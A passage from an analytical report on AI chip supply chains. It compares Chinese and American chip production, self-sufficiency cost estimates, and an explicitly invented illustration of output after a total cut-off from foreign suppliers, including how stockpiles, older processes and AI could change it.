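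The 910C has the most foreign content of the three models. A teardown found that it contained logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through an intermediary, in breach of the controls. Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the ban took effect. Epoch AI expects these stocks to run out in 2026. Its estimates of smuggling are much less certain, because it infers them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors.

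Total output figures understate how fast production from Chinese parts is growing. Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, but many of them used parts from the foreign stockpile. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting only 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A smaller firm, XMC, makes perhaps a tenth as much. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, if it had no other source of HBM, could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

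Analysts disagree about what now limits China's production of AI chips. Epoch AI says it is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, point to a shortage of advanced logic. Both can be true, since Huawei may have secured enough of SMIC's capacity to run short of memory before logic dies, while smaller designers cannot get the dies. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), but that figure covers its many older production lines as well as its advanced ones.

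Chinese chipmakers have strong demand at home. Ma (2026) reports in the state-run Global Times article *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, with 90.8% of it from China. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can supply, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

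### Huawei's chips in use

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They know of only two other sites in China that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity.

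The two researchers, from Epoch AI, measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much power each building could use. They then assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of an older model. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

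The Horinger site is weaker evidence about Chinese chip manufacturing than about Chinese compute, because nearly all its chips are 910Cs, and the teardown of that model found dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. A building that Huawei plans to fill with Ascend 950s should be a better test of Chinese manufacturing. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the building is expected to open in early 2028 and bring the site to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

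Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips are already in commercial use. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, said in December 2026 that they were handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and the model typically began to answer within 277 milliseconds. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), adds that 97.2% of the input was already cached, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 tokens of an average request from scratch.

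DeepSeek's use of Huawei's 950DT chips is good evidence that Huawei's hardware can run a modern model for paying customers. It does not show how much of that hardware was made in China, because Epoch AI estimates that a quarter of 950DTs contain smuggled memory. Training a model is also harder than running one. DeepSeek earlier tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but returned to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run.

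### American fabs, with allied help

The United States already had fabs, toolmakers and chip designers when Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, but it made almost no leading-edge chips for outside customers. The act provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies and a tax credit for 25% of a fab's cost, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. The four largest projects are listed below, with the schedules the companies had announced by early 2026.

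| Company | Main new sites | Products | Schedule | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Phoenix, Arizona | 4-nanometre logic, later 3- and 2-nanometre logic and packaging | First fab running since late 2024, second due in 2027 | $6.6 billion |
| Intel | Chandler, Arizona | 18A logic, at first mostly its own processors | Running since 2025 | $7.9 billion |
| Samsung | Taylor, Texas | 2-nanometre logic, including chips for Tesla | Due to start in 2026 | $4.7 billion |
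| Micron | Boise, Idaho, and Clay, New York | DRAM | First new Idaho fab due in 2027, New York around 2030 | $6.2 billion |

TSMC's plans are the largest. In 2025 it raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. The direct grant is 4% of that sum, although the tax credit is worth far more. During the Second World War, the US government paid for 89% of the investment in American aircraft plants and could decide what they made. TSMC decides which products and processes go to Arizona, in negotiation with its customers and two governments. The US government has more say over Intel, in which it took a stake of about 10% in August 2025.

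The Trump administration has also used tariffs. In January 2026 it put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips but exempted those for American data centres. Under a trade agreement with Taiwan that month, companies that build fabs in the United States can import a limited number of chips free of any wider chip tariff. This exemption rewards a company for building a fab, regardless of where the fab gets its machines and materials. A tariff on those inputs would make American fabs more expensive to build and run.

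### Tracing a chip from Arizona

In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell dies made in Phoenix. Arizona makes only the dies, which account for about 14% of the cost of producing a B200, a Blackwell model, according to the Epoch AI estimate given earlier.

The wafers could come from the plant that Taiwan's GlobalWafers opened in Texas in 2025, but most of the world's supply comes from Asia and Germany. The masks start as blank plates from Hoya or AGC in Japan, and most of the advanced photoresist is also Japanese. TSMC would have to qualify any new American supplier's materials before using them.

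ASML's EUV machines print a chip's finest layers. Part of their light source comes from Cymer in San Diego, but the laser and mirrors come from Germany. American companies supply many of the machines for etching, deposition and inspection, though Lam Research builds many of its machines in Malaysia and Applied Materials builds some in Singapore.

Arizona had no plant for CoWoS packaging, so TSMC had to send the first finished Blackwell wafers to Taiwan to be packaged. HBM for the package came mainly from South Korea, and the substrate contained Ajinomoto's film. Amkor is building a packaging plant near Phoenix where it plans to start production in 2028. SK Hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from the same year, still using memory dies from South Korea.

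TSMC announced its Arizona fab in 2020, but the fab took more than four years to reach volume production, partly because the company could not find enough workers in the state who knew how to install the machines. TSMC sent technicians from Taiwan and brought hundreds of American engineers to Taiwan for training. In 2024 about half of its 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan, according to the New York Times. TSMC has since said that the fab's yields match those of its Taiwanese plants. A company can therefore transfer its know-how overseas if it wants to, much as Rolls-Royce did when Packard learned to build its Merlin engine.

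### How far each case applies to a country alone

China's results probably overstate what it could do without foreign inputs. Under the controls, it has used ASML's DUV machines, South Korean memory, TSMC's wafers and the experience of former ASML staff. Some of this was legal and some was not, but a complete cut-off would have removed most of it. China could still buy Nvidia chips at times, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers tend to choose them when they can. Domestic chip makers therefore had fewer customers to learn from than they would in a real emergency.

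In November 2026, the American government and AI companies moved to stop Chinese firms from smuggling Nvidia chips, renting them in nearby countries and training on the output of American models, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Huawei's output in 2027, after its stock of foreign memory runs out, will be a much better test of China's chip programme than its output so far.

Unlike China, the United States would enter a period of isolation with EUV machines already installed, in fabs in Arizona and Oregon. Its own companies also make much of the other equipment. Those fabs could keep running for a while, until they ran short of photoresist or of parts that only ASML supplies. To multiply their output, the country would need more EUV machines, which it cannot make, or would have to fall back on multi-patterning, as SMIC has. How quickly a fab can start in Arizona with everyone's cooperation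 is little evidence of how long it could run without that cooperation.

### Whether China's gap will close

*China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* (Yu, 2026) describes a nearly frenzied expansion of Chinese capacity. The argument for expecting results is that China can make up for poor yields with volume. According to a report cited by TrendForce, large-scale DUV production could narrow the compute gap, and China's rapidly growing energy supply would offset the chips' higher power consumption. Huawei also links thousands of its weaker chips into single systems, the area where Epoch AI considers it most competitive with Nvidia.

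Software may be less of an obstacle than it was. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to run mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek's December results favour Shan and Patel's view on running models, but there is no comparable success yet in training them.

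The main reason to doubt that Huawei will catch up is Nvidia's own progress. The rated performance of Nvidia's best chip was already almost seven times that of Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. SMIC will probably not get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before 2030. Huawei hopes to get round this limit by stacking one logic die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but it does not plan to use it in Ascend chips until 2030.

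The Council on Foreign Relations goes further and argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. This looks too pessimistic, because a hundredfold increase on Epoch AI's figure for 2026 would be 88 million H100-equivalents, not far below what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. The Council's comparison with imports is more useful. It estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than its own industry could make in any year before 2028 or 2029.

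China could increase its AI chip output about as much as the United States increased aircraft production in the Second World War and still remain far behind Nvidia. In a deliberately optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Chinese memory makers start 18 times as many HBM wafers at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 14 to 20 times what it makes now but less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. American aircraft production grew nearly 16 times in the four years to 1944. China, however, would use a large stock of foreign machines to achieve its increase.

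### Whether America's gap will close

The outlook for American logic production is better. TSMC expects about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips to be in Arizona once its planned fabs are complete. Intel and Samsung would add further American capacity, and Amkor and TSMC plan to package chips nearby. These companies are experienced and can buy the same machines used in Taiwan and South Korea. The main risks are that demand for AI chips falls, costs stay higher than in Asia, or a later government withdraws support.

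Memory will take longer, because Micron's new fabs must make ordinary DRAM before they can add much to the HBM supply. TSMC also keeps most of its research in Taiwan and introduces new processes there first, so its Arizona fabs would gradually fall behind if they were isolated, even if they could get everything else they needed.

The investment does much less to reduce American dependence on foreign equipment and materials. None of the four large projects would produce EUV machines, Zeiss mirrors or Ajinomoto's film. Each new leading-edge fab needs its own EUV machines and years of parts and servicing, so the United States will import more from ASML as it makes more of its own chips.

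## Estimates of a one-nation compute build-up

Economists and consultants have estimated what it would cost to replace foreign chip suppliers, how much American factories would have to grow, and how much chip makers learn from producers abroad. None of these estimates covers a country that loses all inputs from its allies at once and then tries to multiply its output, but their ranges for cost and time are enough for a rough picture of such a cut-off.

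### The price of self-sufficiency

The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, estimated a cost of about $1 trillion in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021). Their estimate is for a hypothetical case in which each major region of the world built its own complete chip industry, large enough to meet its 2019 demand.

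| Activity | Upfront investment, all regions ($ billion) | Extra cost per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Design software and basic circuit designs | 10–30 | 3–10 |
| Chip design | 30–95 | 10–35 |
| Manufacturing equipment | 90–275 | 20–60 |
| Materials | 15–40 | 5–10 |
| Fabs and packaging plants | 755–785 | 7–10 |
| **Total** | **900–1,225** | **45–125** |

The low figures are based on one local firm serving each region's whole market for an activity, and the high figures on three firms sharing it. The American share of the investment would be $350–420 billion and the Chinese share $175–250 billion. If customers bore the full cost, chip prices would rise by 35–65%.

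Fabs and packaging plants account for most of the investment and equipment for only 10–22%, but local equipment would take longer to develop. BCG and SIA allow 2–4 years to build a fab and bring it into production, and 5–15 years of research before new local firms could sell their own designs, software and equipment. If a region had to wait for its own toolmakers before equipping its fabs, the two periods would add up to 7–19 years. EUV lithography took even longer. Researchers first demonstrated it in 1986, and chip makers began using it in production in 2018, after ASML had spent $8 billion on the last phase alone.

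The study also estimates that if Taiwan's contract chip makers were permanently lost, replacing them would take at least three years and $350 billion, even with the rest of the world still trading and ASML still selling machines. Three years is therefore a reasonable minimum for a country that has to do the same kind of work with less help.

These figures are out of date because they cover demand before the AI boom, and BCG's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) repeated the totals without raising them for growth. They also leave out the cost of companies that try to develop a technology and fail, a serious omission for something like EUV. In one respect the estimate is too high for an emergency, because it covers more than 30 types of chip, most of which a government intent on AI could ignore. SIA, which sponsored the study, also had an interest in a high estimate,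 since its members benefit from open trade and subsidies, and the study argues for both. But the omissions mostly make the total too low.

### How far American factories would have to grow

A newer estimate, McKinsey Global Institute's *Ramping up manufacturing in America?* (2026), compares what the United States consumes of about 5,000 products with what its existing factories could make at their busiest rate of the past decade. It calls the ratio of consumption to capacity the ramp-up factor. In 2025 the country imported about $20 billion worth of chip-making machinery and could make about $15 billion worth itself. To replace the imports, capacity would have to grow to $35 billion, a factor of 2.3. The factor is over 10 for AI servers and averages only 1.3 for all manufactured goods.

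The factor of 2.3 for chip machinery is an average by value, so it understates the difficulty of replacing some machines. American companies already make excellent etching and deposition machines and could probably double their output. But the United States has no capacity to make complete EUV machines, so no multiple of its current capacity would be enough. The factor also covers only the replacement of current imports. Installing four times as much machinery each year would require a factor above 9.

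McKinsey Global Institute also estimates the investment needed to make "exposed" imports at home. An import counts as exposed if it meets at least two of three conditions: it is critical to security or the economy, it comes from three or fewer economies, or it comes mostly from geopolitically distant countries. Exposed imports include smartphones, laptops and medicines as well as chips.

| What the United States would make itself | Investment |
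|---|---|
| Exposed imports, from imported components | $500 billion |
| Also their exposed components | $1 trillion |
| Also all their other upstream components | $2 trillion |

Making only the finished goods would cost a quarter as much as also making everything that goes into them, so planners who treat final assembly as independence could overlook most of the cost. Electronics accounts for roughly 40% of the $2 trillion, or $800 billion. These sums all exclude power stations, transport and mines.

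Idle factories would help much less than they did in the 1940s, because a car company could learn to make aircraft engines but its presses and assembly lines cannot make chips. If American manufacturers ran their plants at the busiest rate of the past decade, they could produce another $660 billion of goods a year. More than half of that would be transport equipment and metals, the industries that took on so much wartime aircraft work. Only $44 billion would be electronics, equal to about 5% of the country's electronics imports.

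McKinsey Global Institute expects that a country building factories quickly would have to import much of the equipment, as the United States did when it bought an extra $180 billion of AI-related goods in 2025. Its $2 trillion estimate is therefore the cost of ending dependence gradually while trade continues.

### How fast production grows with allied help

Forecast growth in American fab capacity under the current subsidies is slow by wartime standards. SIA's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) projects that capacity will triple between 2022 and 2032, or grow about 12% a year, whereas aircraft output almost doubled every year from 1940 to 1944. Compute would grow faster than fab capacity because each new generation of chips provides more compute per wafer. The American share of advanced logic capacity would rise from zero to 28%, according to Converge Digest's *Semiconductor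 Industry Association Projects Rapid Expansion in U.S. Capacity*.

One part of the supply chain, advanced packaging, has grown at a wartime pace. According to figures that Epoch AI collected, TSMC could process 13,000–16,000 wafers a month with its CoWoS packaging at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later. TrendForce projected 120,000–130,000 for the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*. That would be about an eight- or ninefold increase in three years, or roughly a doubling every year. TSMC started from a small base, as American aircraft makers did, and it could buy any machine it wanted. Its record is good evidence that chip production is not too complex to surge, but it doesn't show that a country could manage the same growth alone.

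*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a national American project could bring forward the growth of compute by two years. A delay of several years in obtaining new machines would more than cancel that gain.

### Learning that crosses borders

Chip makers' costs fall as they gain experience, and some of that experience comes from abroad. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, measured how much, using 17,089 survey responses from companies that buy chips from contract manufacturers. The responses cover 2004–2019 and exclude memory. Leaving out a constant that hardly matters at large volumes, their model defines a manufacturer's experience with a process as:

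experience = own output with that process + 0.18 × own output with other processes + 0.14 × other countries' output with that process

The cost of a chip is proportional to experience raised to the power −0.36, so each doubling of experience cuts costs by 22% (1 − 2^(−0.36)). A manufacturer learns about seven times as much from one of its own wafers as from a foreign one (1/0.14), but the rest of the world often makes more than seven times as many wafers, so the manufacturer often learns more from foreign production in total.

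Suppose a manufacturer has made 1 million wafers with a new process and other countries have made 14 million. Ignoring its other processes, its experience is 1 + 0.14 × 14, or 2.96 million wafers. If it had developed the process in isolation, its experience would be 1 million wafers and its costs would be 48% higher (2.96^0.36 ≈ 1.48). It would have to produce nearly three times as many wafers itself to make up the difference.

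Goldberg and colleagues also report a learning rate of only 4.5% when they rule out every kind of spillover, both between countries and between a manufacturer's own processes. This estimate is low because the model leaves out knowledge that manufacturers in the data did receive, so it is not the rate at which an isolated country would learn. Chinese manufacturers, for example, entered the market for 90-nanometre chips at lower prices than the pioneers in Taiwan and Japan had charged. Their prices then fell slowly, which appears as slow learning in a model without spillovers.

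Government subsidies for the newcomers' early production could also explain the same price pattern. The researchers cannot rule this out, although they find the pattern in several countries. They also cannot tell whether the knowledge spread through customers, engineers or equipment makers such as ASML.

A government in an emergency could afford to pay 48% more for its chips, but the study's historical findings are more worrying for a country acting alone. Goldberg and colleagues found no case outside the United States of a domestic chip industry that developed without substantial foreign technology. Their cost curve can't be used to estimate how long a country would take to make its first EUV machine, because it describes how quickly a manufacturer improves once it can make a product.

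### A total cut-off, month by month

The numbers in this example are invented. A country with its own leading-edge fabs and packaging plants makes 100 accelerators a month (or 100,000). It suddenly loses every foreign supplier, and it depended on them for the four inputs listed in the table.

| Input | Stock | Supply once the stock is gone | Time until home producers meet the whole need |
|---|---|---|---|
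| Photoresist (a consumable) | 3 months | None | 1 year |
| HBM | 3 months, counting home production | 20% of the need | 3 years |
| Spare parts for EUV machines | 6 months of full running | None, so 3% of the machines in use fail each month | 4 years |
| New EUV machines | None | None | 10 years |

The replacement times are guesses, but estimates from BCG and SIA partly support them. Ten years is the middle of their range for new technology, and three years is within their range for building a fab. One year may be too short for a difficult chemical. BCG and SIA estimate that it would take 2–3 years to replace a large supplier of C4F6, an etching gas with worldwide sales of only about $250 million in 2019, because a plant set up to use the gas cannot switch to another.

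Each month's output is the smallest amount that any of the four inputs allows. Machines wear out only when they run. Domestic HBM producers also stop when photoresist runs out, because they use it to print memory chips.

| Months after the cut-off | Accelerators per month | Scarcest input |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 100 | EUV machines |
| 4–12 | 0 | Photoresist |
| 13–36 | 20 | HBM |
| 37–48 | 95, 92, 89, 86, 84, 81, 79, 76, 74, 72, 70, 68 | Spare parts |
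| 49–120 | 100 | EUV machines |

In four years the country makes as many accelerators as it used to make in 17.5 months. Each change would reach customers some weeks later, because accelerators take time to finish.

Output is back to normal after four years but cannot rise above 100 until the eleventh year, when the first home-made EUV machines arrive.

The next table halves one replacement time at a time and leaves everything else as it was.

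| Change | Output over four years, in months of normal production |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5 |
| Photoresist in 6 months | 18.3 |
| Spare parts in 2 years | 19.8 |
| HBM in 18 months | 25.2 |
| EUV machines in 5 years | 17.5 |

The HBM assumption matters most over four years, because memory is the scarcest input for the longest time. Replacing photoresist sooner only makes the months at 20% come earlier. A faster EUV programme adds nothing in those four years, but it is the only change that would let the country start to grow sooner.

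The gains also depend on each other. Halving the time for HBM alone adds 7.7 months of output and halving the time for spare parts alone adds 2.3, but halving both adds 16.5. With HBM available after 18 months, the machines run hard and use up their spare parts, which then limit output. A government that put all its engineers on the most urgent shortage could therefore gain less than it expected.

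The ranking depends on the invented numbers. If photoresist took three years to replace, which is the upper estimate for C4F6, output would be zero from the fourth month to the thirty-sixth, and the four-year total would fall to 14 months' worth of output. Photoresist would then be the input to work on first.

### Accepting older chips

A government that cannot get new EUV machines could make more chips with older processes. Goldberg and colleagues give the rule of thumb that making lines 30% narrower roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit on a given area. Each generation back therefore roughly doubles the number of wafers needed for the same number of transistors.

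If each new generation needs 30% less electricity for the same calculation, going back one generation multiplies power use by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The table starts from a million Nvidia H100s, each of which draws 700 watts, according to Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*.

| Generations behind the H100's process | Wafers | Power | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
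| 0 | 1× | 1× | 700 MW |
| 1 | 2× | 1.4× | 1,000 MW |
| 2 | 4× | 2.0× | 1,430 MW |
| 3 | 8× | 2.9× | 2,040 MW |
| 4 | 16× | 4.2× | 2,920 MW |

The wafer counts are minimums because older transistors also switch more slowly. They are also based on equally good yields, but SMIC's experience suggests that a process used beyond what its machines were built for can lose many more dies. If half as many dies worked, the number of wafers needed would double again.

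Even so, the number of wafers is not prohibitive. Epoch AI's figures imply that the four largest designers of AI chips used roughly 400,000 advanced wafers for their 2025 chips. BCG and SIA assume that a new fab makes 20,000–35,000 wafers a month, or 240,000–420,000 a year, so one or two could supply the logic for nearly all of that year's leading accelerators. Doing the same with a process three generations older would take about 8 to 13 fabs. That is a lot, but the United States had 43% of the world's capacity for logic between 10 and 22 nanometres in 2019, and it could convert existing fabs to make AI chips, as it converted car plants to make aircraft in the Second World War.

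Power would be harder to find at a larger scale, although it has not always been the tightest limit. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has blamed the shortage of AI capacity on a lack of chips, not electricity, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. A country with spare power could run inefficient chips for a while, but that power would soon run out if each calculation took three times as much and the country was also trying to multiply the number of calculations.

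Logic dies from older fabs would help if logic were the bottleneck, but in the illustration HBM holds output at 20 for two years, so extra dies would go unused. Eight times as much silicon would also need far more packaging. The older fabs also use foreign lithography machines, so they would eventually run short of parts too. Older chips could keep compute growing for some years if the country had enough memory and enough machines already installed.

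### Stockpiling

Stockpiles delay shortages, as American rubber reserves did in 1942, but they help less than one might expect when several inputs are short. In the illustration, doubling the stock of photoresist raises four-year output from 17.5 months to 18.7, while doubling HBM instead raises it to 19.1 and doubling spare parts to 19.0. Doubling all three raises it only to 21.3, because the extra stocks last months and replacements take years.

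HBM is also the most expensive of these inputs to stockpile. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Since HBM makers are already sold out, a government could build a reserve only by taking memory from accelerators. If it set aside a fifth of the country's purchases, it would take five years to collect a year's worth.

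As demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grows, an untouched reserve covers fewer months of use. Micron put the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. If prices had stayed the same, a year's supply at the 2024 rate would have lasted about six months at the 2025 rate. New accelerators also tend to need newer memory, which makes old stacks less useful.

Finished accelerators are a better store of compute. Tyres wear out and fuel burns, but a chip can keep calculating for years. A government that expected a cut-off could buy as many accelerators as possible while its allies were still selling, and use them in the meantime. Chinese companies similarly bought up memory before the American ban of December 2024.

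To support a surge after the cut-off, the country would have to stockpile production equipment. Ten extra EUV machines would cost more than $2 billion, which is small compared with the price of a leading-edge fab, but they would take up about two and a half months of ASML's 2025 output. They would also need parts and servicing. Because they take the longest to replace of the items listed, they would probably be a more valuable hedge than chemicals bought for the same sum.

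### Redesigning around a missing input

Engineers could design accelerators that need less of whatever is scarce. Huawei has done this with the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory than its other AI chips. If engineers in the illustration took a year to halve the HBM in each accelerator, output from month 13 to month 36 would rise from 20 to 40 a month, and the four-year total would rise from 17.5 to 20.8 months. Doubling any single stock would add less, but the gain is partly offset because an accelerator with less memory does less work on large models.

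Redesign works better for some inputs than others. A chip designer can choose a different kind of memory and accept a slower product. A fab that has lost its etching gas must qualify another, perhaps separately for each process. C4F6 etches 30% faster than the nearest alternative, so even a successful switch away from it could reduce the output of the same machines. The only option for a leading-edge process that has lost EUV is to go back to older machines and accept the extra wafers and power.

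### AI as a source of engineers

All these replacement times assume that the work moves at the pace of human engineers. AI could speed it up, and know-how seems to be the kind of input AI could most easily replace. Systems that can read every paper and patent on a process, run simulations and suggest the next experiment might recover some of the know-how that departing foreign specialists took with them.

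Davidson and Hadshar (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *The Industrial Explosion*. They imagine AI watching manual workers through phones or other sensors and guiding them in real time. They estimate that bringing ordinary workers closer to the level of the best would double output, running companies better would triple it, and moving people from office jobs to manual work would double it again. Together, these changes would multiply output by 12, which they round to about 10. Robots would later replace the workers and build more robots, with their number at first doubling in about a year. Davidson and Hadshar describe the paper as a rough research note.

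Davidson and Hadshar's analysis leaves out foreign suppliers. They guess that resource constraints will not hold growth back, because economies have always found substitutes, new deposits or more efficient methods. This is reasonable for raw materials over decades, but it doesn't cover a sudden embargo on machines. One of their estimates divides the value of physical capital in American manufacturing by the value manufacturers add in a year, which gives a doubling time of about two years without counting any gains from AI. The calculation assumes that a dollar of output from a food factory could become a dollar's worth of any machine. It also assumes that the imported equipment American factories use will remain available.

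The paper acknowledges near its end that a type of physical capital could become a bottleneck if it improves more slowly than robots do and has no good alternative. EUV lithography fits that description. If the supply of EUV machines were fixed, ten times as much labour would raise output very little. Nor can a tenfold increase in current production supply an input that the country doesn't make at all.

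AI would therefore have to shorten replacement times, and how far it could do so depends on how much of each delay is spent thinking. If AI cut every time in the illustration to a tenth, the cut-off would barely affect the country. Replacement photoresist and spare parts would be ready before stocks ran out, HBM would be short for less than three weeks, and new EUV machines would be available after a year.

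Much of the work is physical, however. Suppose that building and equipping a fab takes two of the three years for HBM, the low end of the range from BCG and SIA, and that AI does the rest ten times faster. The replacement then takes 24 + 12/10 months, or just over two years. If building, polishing and testing take half of the ten years for EUV, the same speed-up leaves five and a half years. Each test that depends on finished chips also takes months, however quickly AI interprets the results.

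AI could also shorten some of the physical work. Better simulations would reduce the number of tests, and well-directed crews could build faster. Davidson and Hadshar note that very ambitious factories have gone up in less than a year when people tried hard. If AI halved all the replacement times, four-year output would double from 17.5 to 35 months of normal production. New EUV machines would still take five years, longer than the whole American build-up of 1940–1944.
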